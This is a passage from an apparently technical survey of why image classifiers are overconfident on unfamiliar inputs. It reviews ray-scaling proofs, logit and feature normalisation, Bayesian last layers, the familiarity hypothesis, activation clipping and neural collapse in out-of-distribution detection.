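In that last region V and a are fixed, and the lead of class c over class k is

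α (v_c − v_k)·x + (a_c − a_k)

Let c be the class with the largest v_k·x. The gap between its logit and any other is a constant plus a term that grows in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of c goes to 1 as α increases. This is the stretching argument applied to pixels instead of features. The two are closely linked because, in the last region, the feature vector h is a constant vector plus α times a fixed vector. Unless that fixed vector is zero, the direction of h converges and its length grows without limit.

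The proof requires a single largest v_k·x, so it assumes that no two rows of V are identical in any region. "Almost every" image excludes only those for which two different rows tie. The assumption fails, for example, in a region where all units of the last stage are off, because h is then constant and every row is zero. Hein and colleagues consider such cases hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. A failure in one region would invalidate the result only there. Enforcing identical rows during training would be one way to avoid overconfidence, but they leave open how to do this.

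Some newer convolutional networks fall outside the theorem for another reason. ConvNeXt, for example, standardises each image's pooled feature vector before the last layer, so |h| has an upper limit however bright the image. Confidence can still be high, because the class vectors can be long, but the logits cannot grow without limit along the ray.

The softmax alone is not responsible for confidence far from the training data. A radial-basis network is a classifier whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points:

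f_k(x) = sum over training points x_l of α_kl exp(−γ |x − x_l|²)

Far from all training points every bump is close to zero, so all logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues work out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences of their weights α_kl over all training points, and let A be the largest such total. If

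r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

then every class probability lies within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, a distance of 2.64 keeps every probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Hein and colleagues describe a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

### What the theorem leaves out

Hein and colleagues measured how much scaling real networks need by multiplying images of uniform random noise by increasing factors until the confidence reached 99.9%. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNets on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 28.1 on SVHN, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 9.9 on CIFAR-100. So although the theorem describes what happens as the factor grows to infinity, modest factors were typically enough to make these networks almost certain.

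However, pixel values here must lie between 0 and 1, and a scaled-up image usually exceeds this range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. When they clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. This result does not follow from the theorem, because a clipped image no longer lies on the original ray. At a scaling factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the image is mostly white with dark and coloured specks.

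The paper's measurements on ordinary valid images are more relevant to practice. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 network after normal training and after adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), a method from the same paper. Half of each ACET training batch consists of noise. For each noise image, the method searches for the nearby image on which the network is most confident, and the loss penalises that confidence.

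| Images | Normal training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

The normally trained network was far too confident on house numbers and noise, although every pixel was in range. The theorem is consistent with these results but does not explain them, because it only describes very large α. ACET removed nearly all confidence on noise and much of it on house numbers, but had no effect on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. It also pushed the confident region further out, raising the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3 and reaching a factor of 3 × 10^15 on MNIST. The theorem still holds, however, because the network still has ReLUs and a linear last layer.

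Temperature scaling does not remove the limit either. It divides every lead by the same fixed number, so a lead that grows without bound still does.

### Why training lengthens the vectors

The cross-entropy loss rewards length once the network classifies its training images correctly. Gradient descent pushes h in the direction w_y − (p_1 w_1 + … + p_C w_C), as the previous section derived. With zero biases, the part of this push that points along h is

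(z_y − (p_1 z_1 + … + p_C z_C)) / |h|

The bracket is the correct class's logit minus a weighted average of all logits. If the correct class has the highest logit, this difference is positive and the push lengthens h, unless all the logits are equal. In the running example, where class 1 is correct, the total push is 0.25, and 0.09 of it points outward.

The growth does not stop on its own. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, study a linear classifier with fixed features. They assume that the data are separable, meaning that some weight vector w* classifies every training example correctly. For two classes, flipping the signs of one class's feature vectors x_n makes w*·x_n positive for every example. The loss on an example always falls as w·x_n rises, so a small step along w* lowers the loss on every example. The gradient therefore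 cannot be zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with small steps drives the gradient to zero, which is possible only if the length of w goes to infinity.

A single example with one feature equal to 1 shows how fast this happens. For large w, the loss is close to exp(−w), and its slope has the same size. So w grows at the rate exp(−w), and the solution is w ≈ log t after t steps. Soudry and colleagues prove that the general case behaves in the same way:

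w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin separator, the shortest vector for which every ŵ·x_n is at least 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the weight vector converges in direction while its length keeps growing. A version of this result with one vector per class holds for multiclass cross-entropy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes late training as a growing norm combined with a slow rotation toward the maximum-margin direction.

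Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Loss can rise while error falls because increasing the norm makes the network more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. The loss on a misclassified image grows roughly in proportion to the norm, while the loss on a correctly classified image can fall only to zero.

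Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, observed this in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 150, the average test loss rose, entirely because of misclassified images, and the calibration error rose too. To slow this process, they replaced cross-entropy with the focal loss, −(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. With γ = 3, an image whose correct class has probability 0.9 contributes about 0.4% of the gradient it would under cross-entropy. Late in training, the last-layer weights had a smaller norm than under cross-entropy, and the network was better calibrated. The focal loss only slows the process because it, too, reaches its minimum when the correct class has probability 1.

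The theorem of Soudry and colleagues treats the features as fixed, but in a real network they change too. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) extend the margin result to convolutional and other ReLU networks in which all layers learn. The network must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. In a plain homogeneous network of L layers, scaling every weight by 1 + δ scales each class vector by 1 + δ and the feature vector by (1 + δ)^(L−1), so most of the growth in the logits comes from the features. This relation does not hold exactly in networks with biases.

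Tian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying ordinary training. Weight decay keeps the class vectors short and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the network can reach high confidence on its training images only by producing long feature vectors. They found that calibration got worse while feature length was rising and the angles were changing slowly.

Weight decay gives the loss a finite minimum, so the vectors in practical networks do not grow forever, but they still end up long. Hein and colleagues trained their overconfident networks with a weight decay of 0.0005, and Wei and colleagues used the same value for a 40-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The residual network's logit vectors averaged 12.8 in length on familiar images and 10.9 on house numbers. With ten classes, a logit vector of length 10.9 can give a confidence of up to 0.9999.

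### Controlling length during training

Wei and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence by penalizing the length of the logit vector. The penalty cut the average length to 1.90 for familiar images and 1.74 for house numbers, but OOD detection got worse. The share of OOD images accepted (FPR95), averaged over six datasets, rose from 49.5% to 57.6%. Shortening all logit vectors lowers confidence on all images, but it doesn't help tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones if the vectors for both shrink together.

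Their own method, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector z by its length during training. The loss becomes

L = −log( exp(z_y / (τ|z|)) / (exp(z_1 / (τ|z|)) + … + exp(z_C / (τ|z|))) )

with a fixed constant τ, which was 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Doubling z leaves this loss unchanged, so the network can lower it only by changing the direction of the logit vector. After training, the confidence comes from the ordinary logits, without the division. FPR95 fell from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100, with almost the same accuracy as before.

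The average logit length was now 1.48 on familiar images and 0.49 on house numbers. Their ratio matters more than their size. Rescaling these logits to restore the old average of 12.8 on familiar images would put house numbers at 4.2, compared with 10.9 under cross-entropy. Without rescaling, the network is extremely underconfident. It is right about 95% of the time, but ten logits with a combined length of 1.48 cannot give any class a probability above 0.35. Its calibration error was 67 percentage points before temperature scaling and 0.4 after, slightly better than the cross-entropy network's 0.7 after the same treatment.

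*T2FNorm*, by Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, rescales the feature vector h instead of the logits. In their setup, the network rescales h to length 10 during training and when it chooses a class. To decide whether an image is OOD, it instead multiplies h by 10, which preserves differences in length. With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 53.4% for cross-entropy, 22.1% for LogitNorm and 19.7% for T2FNorm, and accuracy stayed at about 95%. Under T2FNorm, feature vectors were on average six times as long for familiar images as for OOD images, compared with 1.13 times under cross-entropy.

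When Regmi and colleagues also fixed the length during OOD scoring, FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 48.7%, erasing most of the gain. Feature length thus carries much of the information that separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones in this network. Neither loss explicitly rewards short vectors for unfamiliar images. Regmi and colleagues suggest that such images lack the combinations of features that the network learned to detect, so they activate few channels. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that every unfamiliar image will have a short vector.

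Wei and colleagues found that LogitNorm lowered the energy score's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 26.8% to 19.1%, but Regmi and colleagues found an increase, from 34.5% to 55.3% on average over three architectures. The results probably differ because Wei and colleagues divided the short logits by a temperature of 0.1 before computing the score, while Regmi and colleagues used the score without a tuned parameter. Energy scores from a network trained with LogitNorm are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the logits were scaled.

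More recent work also keeps some information about feature length or position. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that LogitNorm pulls features toward the origin and concentrates them in a few directions. Their argument depends on logit length being roughly proportional to feature length. They measured this relation in two ResNets on four datasets, but their lower bound for it can fail if much of the feature vector h lies in directions that don't affect the logits.

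Their loss, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from h to the borders between the predicted class and the other classes. With zero biases, this distance doubles when h doubles, so lengthening h still does not lower the training loss. The method has no constant to tune. The table shows FPR95 for a ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Near-OOD images resemble the training classes more than far-OOD images do.

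| Training loss | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.5% | 65.7% |
| LogitNorm | 31.3% | 68.6% |
| ELogitNorm | 27.7% | 64.5% |

Controlling length helped considerably with images clearly different from the training data, but hardly at all with similar ones. On CIFAR-100, both methods made near-OOD detection worse, from 54.8% to 62.9% for LogitNorm and to 59.5% for ELogitNorm. An image from an unknown but related class can evidently produce logits as large as those of an image from a known class.

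The benefit of full normalisation also depends on the dataset. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares no, partial and full normalisation of the features across several detectors. On CIFAR-10, partial and full normalisation improved detection by similar amounts. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, full normalisation made detection substantially worse, while partial normalisation still helped. Results from CIFAR-10 alone are therefore weak evidence for removing feature length altogether.

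Tian and colleagues adjust the feature length instead of holding it constant. They replace |h| in the logits with (|h| + β)/α, and the network learns α and β during training. The offset β can supply the length that all training images need, so |h| can vary from image to image. After training, they adjust β on held-out familiar images and shrink short feature vectors further. This cut a wide ResNet's calibration error from 15.3 to 6.7 percentage points on distorted CIFAR-10 images and from 23.9 to 8.1 on distorted CIFAR-100 images.

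*Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses features from the background of training images as stand-ins for OOD features and shortens them during training. The method needs no extra images, but it relies on OOD images having backgrounds similar to those in the training set.

### Uncertainty about the last layer

Length raises confidence without limit partly because the network uses a single set of class vectors, as if the training data had determined them exactly. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace this single set with a probability distribution. For two classes, one weight vector w is enough, and the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−w·h)). They give w a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ and average the probability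 over it. To a good approximation, this replaces the logit with

z = μ·h / √(1 + (π/8) hᵀΣh)

The numerator grows in proportion to |h|, and for long feature vectors so does the square root, because hᵀΣh grows with the square of |h|. The ratio therefore approaches a finite limit of magnitude at most |μ| / √((π/8) λ_min), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

Suppose that μ·h equals the length of h, and that hᵀΣh is half the squared length. At length 3, the averaged confidence is 0.86, compared with 0.95 for a single weight vector. At length 10, the two values are 0.90 and 0.99995. The averaged confidence keeps rising with length but stays below 0.91, however long h becomes. Averaging does not change the predicted class, because z has the same sign as μ·h.

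Combined with the ray argument of Hein and colleagues, this bounds the confidence on any scaled-up image. The result requires uncertainty only in the last layer, but Kristiadi and colleagues prove it only for two classes. The bound can also be weak, since the limit may be close to 1 if Σ is small.

They get Σ from a Laplace approximation, which takes the trained weights as the mean and derives the covariance from the curvature of the loss. The variance is large in directions of w that the training data hardly constrain. They also have to choose a prior variance, and they pick one that makes confidence high on held-out familiar images and low on uniform noise. The method requires no retraining and took 23 seconds to fit on CIFAR-10.

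In one experiment on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the inputs were noise images multiplied by 100. The method reduced average confidence on these images from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal 50%, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 97.6%. The method also lowered confidence on familiar test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

With all ten CIFAR-10 classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, average confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4%, but on MNIST it stayed at 99.9%. The geometry suggests why. When feature vectors are very long, each sampled set of class vectors gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the averaged confidence is the share of samples with the same top class. If the class vectors vary too little between samples to change the top class, averaging has almost no effect. The better of two methods for putting a distribution on all layers lowered MNIST confidence to 55.6%.

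The effect on unscaled OOD images was smaller. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9% on house numbers and from 97.1% to 92.8% on the familiar test images. AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%, so the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images barely changed.

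## Where unfamiliar images land in feature space

Multiplying an image's pixel values by a large factor makes its feature vector long, but deployed classifiers rarely receive such images. They are more likely to receive photographs of new kinds of objects, and several studies have found that these have shorter feature vectors than photographs of familiar objects. Shorter vectors should lower the network's confidence, yet it is often close to 100%. Other work reports that unfamiliar images produce a few unusually large activations (entries of the feature vector), which suggests longer vectors, but the same image can have a few large activations and still have a shorter vector overall.

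### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the largest logit is low for an object from a new class mainly because the object lacks features the network has learned to detect, not because the network detects anything new about it. Such an object tends to activate fewer of the features that have positive weights for any known class, which lowers its largest logit.

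They cite Vaze and colleagues, who trained a VGG network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that images of the other four had much shorter feature vectors. To find out why, they trained their own DenseNet on a similar split and counted how many features each image activated. On average, about ten features exceeded an activation of 1 for images of known classes, compared with six for images of new classes. New objects activated fewer features at all but the lowest thresholds.

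Another experiment tested whether the missing features belong to the object or to its background. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight classes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, and held out seven others. They then blurred the object in photographs of the known classes, left the background sharp, and recorded how each activation changed. If blurring the object lowers a feature's activation, that feature responds to something on the object.

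For each image of a held-out class, they compared each feature's contribution to the top logit with its average contribution in known images. In the image with the lowest top logit, the features that blurring affected contributed a total of 7.5 less than average. Of this shortfall, 6.2 came from features that respond to the object and have a positive weight for the predicted class. The sign of a weight is meaningful because each feature's weights summed to nearly zero across classes, as expected after training with weight decay.

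The same group of features accounted for almost all the variation in the score across the 857 images of held-out classes. In the images with the highest scores, these features contributed more than in an average known image. The unfamiliar images that are hardest to detect therefore contained the familiar features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the high confidence that networks give to new classes closely resembling the training classes.

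Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions of their hypothesis:

- Hiding a known object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC for telling them from new ones from 67% to 54%.
- Training on more classes should produce more informative features. With ten known and ten new CIFAR-100 classes, adding the other 80 classes to training raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, although the score still used only the ten known classes.
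- The largest logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector is from the nearest class mean and uses the same weighting of features for every class. On the CIFAR-10 split, the AUROCs were 88.3% and 59.7%.

The Mahalanobis result is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests, because other distance-based detectors do well. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) reports an average AUROC of 92.2% for a CIFAR-10 network using the distance to the nearest training features, against 90.0% using the energy score. The blurring experiment supports the hypothesis more directly.

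### How a shorter vector can give near-certainty

A calculation shows how little a lower score need affect the confidence. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, the top logit is L, and all other logits are zero. The confidence is then

p = 1 / (1 + 999 exp(−L))

| Lead of the top class (L) | Confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.999998 | 20.00 |
| 12 | 0.994 | 12.01 |
| 9.1 | 0.90 | 9.21 |
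| 6.9 | 0.50 | 7.60 |

If familiar images typically have a lead of 20 and unfamiliar ones a lead of 12, a threshold of 16 on the energy score separates them easily, but the network is still 99.4% confident on the unfamiliar images. Detection only requires the two groups to differ, but the lead on unfamiliar images would have to fall much further before the confidence became reasonable.

If the biases are zero and the class vectors form a simplex, the lead is proportional to the length of the feature vector times its cosine with the class vector. A drop in the lead from 20 to 12 could come from a vector that is 20% shorter and has a 25% smaller cosine. A difference in length alone can have a much smaller effect. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Regmi and colleagues, the feature vectors of familiar images were only 1.13 times as long as those of unfamiliar ones. Shortening a vector by that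 factor would reduce a lead of 20 to 17.7 and leave the confidence at 0.99998.

Confidence can also rank an unfamiliar image above a familiar one. Suppose a familiar photograph of a dog has logits of 20 and 19 for two similar breeds and zero for every other class. Its confidence is 0.73, lower than the unfamiliar image's 0.994, but its energy score is 20.3, well above the unfamiliar image's 12. ImageNet has many similar classes, so this may be one reason the energy score detects OOD images better than confidence does there.

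### Angles to the class vectors

Liu and Qin looked at direction as well as length. Under neural collapse, the centred features of each class gather around the direction of the class vector. Training pulls familiar images toward this arrangement, and Liu and Qin reasoned that unfamiliar images would be less well aligned because the network isn't trained on them.

They tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the out-of-distribution images. From early in training, the average cosine between the centred feature vector and the predicted class's vector was higher for the CIFAR-10 images than for the house numbers, so the difference in alignment does not require full collapse. By epoch 50, a detector based on the idea had an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 91.3% for confidence.

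Their detector adds a measure of direction to a measure of size:

score = w_c·(h − μ_G) / |h − μ_G| + α (|h_1| + |h_2| + …)

Here c is the predicted class and μ_G is the mean training feature. The first term is the cosine between the centred feature vector h − μ_G and the class vector, multiplied by the length of the class vector, so it doesn't depend on the length of h − μ_G. The second term is the sum of the sizes of all activations, weighted by the constant α.

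For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the choice of size measure affected how well OOD photographs from iNaturalist could be detected. The angle term alone had an AUROC of 92.7%. Adding the sum of activations raised this to 97.0%, adding the ordinary length raised it to 94.0%, and adding the largest activation made no difference. Familiar images in this network thus seem to differ from unfamiliar ones more in their total activation than in their largest activation.

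The cross-entropy loss rewards longer feature vectors, but only for training images. This explains the greater length of familiar features more directly than Liu and Qin's proposal that the simplex arrangement needs room to spread out. Their explanation is incomplete because a simplex can have any size.

In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) propose a stronger claim about direction, that the mean feature vector of an OOD dataset becomes perpendicular to every class mean as training continues. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of using convolutional layers) for 6,000 steps. They used CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers as OOD data. In both networks, the average absolute cosine between the OOD mean and the class means became small.

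The mean of the OOD images can have a small cosine with every class mean even when each image has a large cosine with one of them. Suppose ten class means are perpendicular, and the OOD images are divided evenly among them, each pointing exactly along one class mean. The average of these images has a cosine of only 0.32 with each class mean. With 1,000 classes, the cosine would be 0.03. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the OOD mean and does not cover every OOD image.

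Their detector, also called NECO, finds the directions along which the training features vary most and computes the share of a feature vector's length that lies in them:

NECO(h) = |P h| / |h|

where P projects h onto those directions. The theorem assumes variability collapse, a simplex of class means and a perpendicular OOD mean. Under these assumptions, some number of directions gives the OOD mean a score of zero and familiar images a score above zero. The perpendicularity is an empirical observation that the theorem takes as given.

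With the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, NECO had an average AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 88.6% for confidence. With a CIFAR-100 network, NECO did better than confidence when the OOD images were house numbers (88.6% vs. 77.3%) but worse when they came from CIFAR-10 (70.3% vs. 75.4%), whose photographs are similar to the training images. Lack of alignment with the training features therefore seems to distinguish images that are very different from the training set better than it distinguishes related new classes.

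### A few large activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021) report a result in *ReAct* that seems to contradict all this. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and averaged each of its 2,048 features over many images. The averages were nearly the same across features for ImageNet photographs but varied widely for iNaturalist photographs, with sharp peaks in some features. They argue that such peaks produce overconfident predictions.

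Their remedy, ReAct, clips every activation at an upper limit c before the last layer:

h_j becomes min(h_j, c)

The clipping limit c was 1.00, which is higher than 90% of the activations on familiar images. With the energy score, clipping reduced the FPR95 on iNaturalist from 55.7% to 20.4%. The average over four OOD datasets fell from 58.4% to 31.4%, while classification accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%. Lowering the limit to 0.50 raised the average FPR95 to 74.6%, so clipping helps only if it leaves most activations on familiar images intact. Clipping helped less when confidence itself was the score, reducing FPR95 from 67.0% to 58.3%.

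The average activations of OOD images can have sharp peaks even if each image has smaller activations than familiar images do. Suppose a network has ten classes and ten features, and each class activates only its own feature, at 10. Averaged over all classes, each feature has a mean of 1. If an OOD dataset of similar pictures activates only the third feature, at 5, its average has a peak of 5, although each OOD image peaks half as high as each familiar image. This effect could contribute to the contrast between iNaturalist and ImageNet, because the iNaturalist test images are mostly plants, while ImageNet covers a thousand varied classes. The improvement in detection is better evidence that activations are distributed differently within individual images, because the detector scores each image separately.

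Sun and colleagues suggest batch normalisation as a cause, because it rescales activations with means and variances estimated from the training images, which may not suit OOD images. When they recomputed these statistics from a batch of OOD images, the peaks disappeared. The AUROC on iNaturalist was 99.6%, compared with 90.0% for the ordinary network and 96.2% with ReAct. But this test requires knowing in advance which images are OOD, and processing them differently could itself help to separate them from familiar ones. Networks with two other kinds of normalisation also showed irregular activations on OOD images, and clipping helped them too, so a mismatch in batch statistics cannot be the only cause.

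In the ImageNet network, clipping helped only when applied after the last stage. Clipping at the end of the first, second and third stages raised the average FPR95 from 58.4% to 84.8%, 76.3% and 63.9%, respectively. The studies that found shorter or less aligned vectors also measured features just before the last linear layer, so a difference between layers cannot explain the apparent conflict.

The choice of dataset explains more of it. Liu and Qin tested several detectors on the same two networks, with six OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The table shows the average AUROC.

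| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 89.8% | 81.5% |
| Energy score | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Energy score with ReAct | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| NECO | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| Angle term of Liu and Qin | 90.5% | 84.4% |
| Angle and size terms | 90.5% | 88.6% |

Clipping and the size term both helped on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 clipping slightly hurt and the size term didn't help. In Liu and Qin's test, NECO barely beat confidence on CIFAR-10, and its FPR95 was worse, at 49.5% compared with 37.2%. Ben Ammar and colleagues had reported a clear advantage for NECO with the same architecture and training set. The two tests used different OOD datasets and trained networks, and Liu and Qin multiplied NECO by the largest logit, which Ben Ammar and colleagues recommend for vision transformers. NECO's advantage on convolutional networks therefore appears to depend on the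 details of the test.

### One vector that fits both accounts

A feature vector can be shorter than usual, have fewer active features and still contain unusually large activations. Suppose the predicted class has a weight of 0.5 on each of 40 features and zero on the rest, while the other 999 classes have zero weight on those 40. A familiar image activates all 40 features at 1. An unfamiliar image activates 16 of them at 1 and another 4 at 2.

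| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 40 | 20 |
| Largest activation | 1 | 2 |
| Length of h | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Sum of activations | 40 | 24 |
| Cosine with the class vector | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Lead of the top class | 20 | 12 |
| Confidence | 0.999998 | 0.994 |
| Lead after clipping at 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Confidence after clipping at 1 | 0.999998 | 0.957 |

The unfamiliar image lacks half the familiar features, as Dietterich and Guyer would expect, and its vector is less aligned with the class vector. Its four large activations still add 2 to the lead. Clipping removes that contribution but does not affect the familiar image. The sum of activations also separates the two images better than vector length does, because length squares the activations and so gives large ones more weight. Liu and Qin's size measures ranked in the same order on ImageNet.

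The example suggests an explanation of ReAct that is consistent with the familiarity hypothesis. Once activations are capped, an image needs many active features to get a high logit, and familiar images tend to have more of them. Real vectors don't separate as cleanly as those in the example, since ReAct's usual threshold also clips about a tenth of the activations on familiar images. RankFeat, a method described in a later section, offers a different explanation of why clipping works.

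Which pattern dominates probably depends on the image. An image from a new class that closely resembles a training class can activate most of the familiar features and receive high confidence without any extreme activation. In a network trained mostly on animals and objects, an image of a plant may activate only a few features, some of them strongly. Dataset averages and detection scores do not establish how common each case is.

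### When an extreme activation is unavoidable

If scaling up an input to any network with a linear last layer and a softmax drives the probability of some class to 1, at least one activation just before the last layer must go to infinity. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024) prove this in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*.

For the probability of class c to approach 1, its lead over every other class must grow without limit. The class vectors and biases are fixed after training, so h must grow without limit, and because h has finitely many entries, at least one of them must too. Hein and colleagues showed that scaling up images produces such growth in ReLU networks. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reasoned in the opposite direction, from the confidence back to the features, and their theorem doesn't require ReLUs.

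The theorem implies little about a confidence of 0.99, or even 0.999998, because a finite lead is enough for either. In the example above, the familiar image reached 0.999998 with no activation above 1. The theorem is consistent with the finding that many ordinary OOD photographs have short feature vectors, because it describes a limit that those photographs do not approach.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues use large activations as a warning sign instead of clipping them. They choose a threshold τ above nearly all activations on familiar images and compute

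CEA(h) = |max(h − τ, 0)|

so only the amount by which each activation exceeds τ counts. They then add a multiple of this to an existing novelty score, which is higher for inputs that look unfamiliar. For images, τ is 1.1 times the 99.999th percentile of familiar activations. Fewer than one familiar activation in 100,000 is that large, whereas one in ten exceeds the usual ReAct limit. The two methods therefore mean very different things by a large activation.

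When confidence was used to detect scaled-up inputs, the method improved AUROC by an average of 45.6% across five tabular datasets, two of which contain hospital records. The theory predicts extreme activations when one variable is scaled by a large factor, as in this test, so the size of the gain doesn't indicate how well the method would work on ordinary photographs of unfamiliar objects.

### Does neural collapse help or harm detection?

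Neural collapse arranges the features of familiar images in a regular pattern, which might make unfamiliar images easier to detect. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haas and colleagues that found better OOD detection in more collapsed networks. Liu and Qin's results are consistent with this. Familiar features cluster more tightly in CIFAR-10 networks than in ImageNet networks, and on CIFAR-10 the angle term was enough without feature size.

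Neural collapse does not constrain where an OOD image lands in feature space. A network could map a new kind of animal onto the mean of a similar known class, and no detector that uses only the feature vector could then tell it from a typical member of that class. Collapse also removes differences between images of the same class, some of which might help to recognise something new. The benefit that Dietterich and Guyer found from 80 additional training classes suggests that a richer set of features improves detection, which is consistent with this concern. They did not measure collapse, so their experiment does not test the idea directly.

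*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* linked stronger collapse to worse performance on test images or new tasks, not to worse detection of unfamiliar images. Detecting an unfamiliar image requires separating it from the known classes, whereas learning a new task requires features that still distinguish unfamiliar images from one another. Stronger collapse could therefore help detection and harm transfer in the same network.

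Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked whether the degree of collapse predicts which detector works best. They compared 20 detection scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. They used a separate image-and-text model to measure how far each OOD dataset was from the training classes, and grouped the datasets as near, middle or far.

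On VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit were most often among the best detectors for near-OOD images. For far-OOD images, scores based on cosines, distances to class borders and nearest neighbours did better. On the vision transformer, the best scores for middle and far datasets mostly measured how poorly a feature vector fits the main directions of the training features. A geometric explanation of a convolutional network may therefore not apply to a transformer.

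They measured collapse in each network in eight ways, covering the spread within classes, the evenness of the class means and class vectors, and the alignment between the two. The detectors tended to rank in a similar order on networks with similar measures. The correlation was between 0.31 and 0.68 for three ways of training VGG-13, and 0.59 for the vision transformer. Detectors that compare features with class prototypes or class borders were generally stronger in more collapsed networks. These correlations do not show that collapse causes the differences. They also concern only the order of the detectors, not whether more collapse makes detection better overall.

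Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also trained a model on the VGG-13 results to suggest a shortlist of detectors from a network's collapse measures, its training set and the distance group of the OOD data. They applied it unchanged to ResNet-18 and measured how far the best detector on each shortlist fell short of the best of all 20. The average shortfall was 51% smaller than that of the best fixed choice for near-OOD images, 67% smaller for the middle group and 84% smaller for far-OOD images. The results were only slightly worse when the model had no information about the training set, so the collapse measures provided most of the useful information.

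However, the comparison favours the shortlists, because each was scored by its best detector and contained about four to six on average, while each fixed choice was a single detector. A user without OOD images would not know which detector on the list to pick. A fixed list of the same length would have been a fairer baseline, so the reported reductions probably overstate what the collapse measures contribute.

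## What a dominant feature direction is

ReAct treats large activations one at a time. A related explanation of overconfidence is that the features of unfamiliar images are concentrated along one dominant direction in feature space, which largely determines the prediction. *RankFeat* (Song, Sebe and Wang, 2022) bases this explanation on the singular value decomposition (SVD) of an image's feature map. Other researchers use similar terms for directions they compute from different matrices, and a finding about one of these directions may not hold for the others.

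| Direction | Computed from | Same for every image? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading piece of a feature map | one image's activations, channels × positions | no |
| Principal direction of a dataset | the feature vectors of many images, one per row | yes |
| Leading direction of the weights | the last-layer matrix W, one class vector per row | yes |
| Average feature | the mean of many feature vectors, without an SVD | yes |

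Before pooling, the last feature map of ResNet-50 is a matrix X with 2,048 rows (channels) and 49 columns (positions). The SVD writes it as

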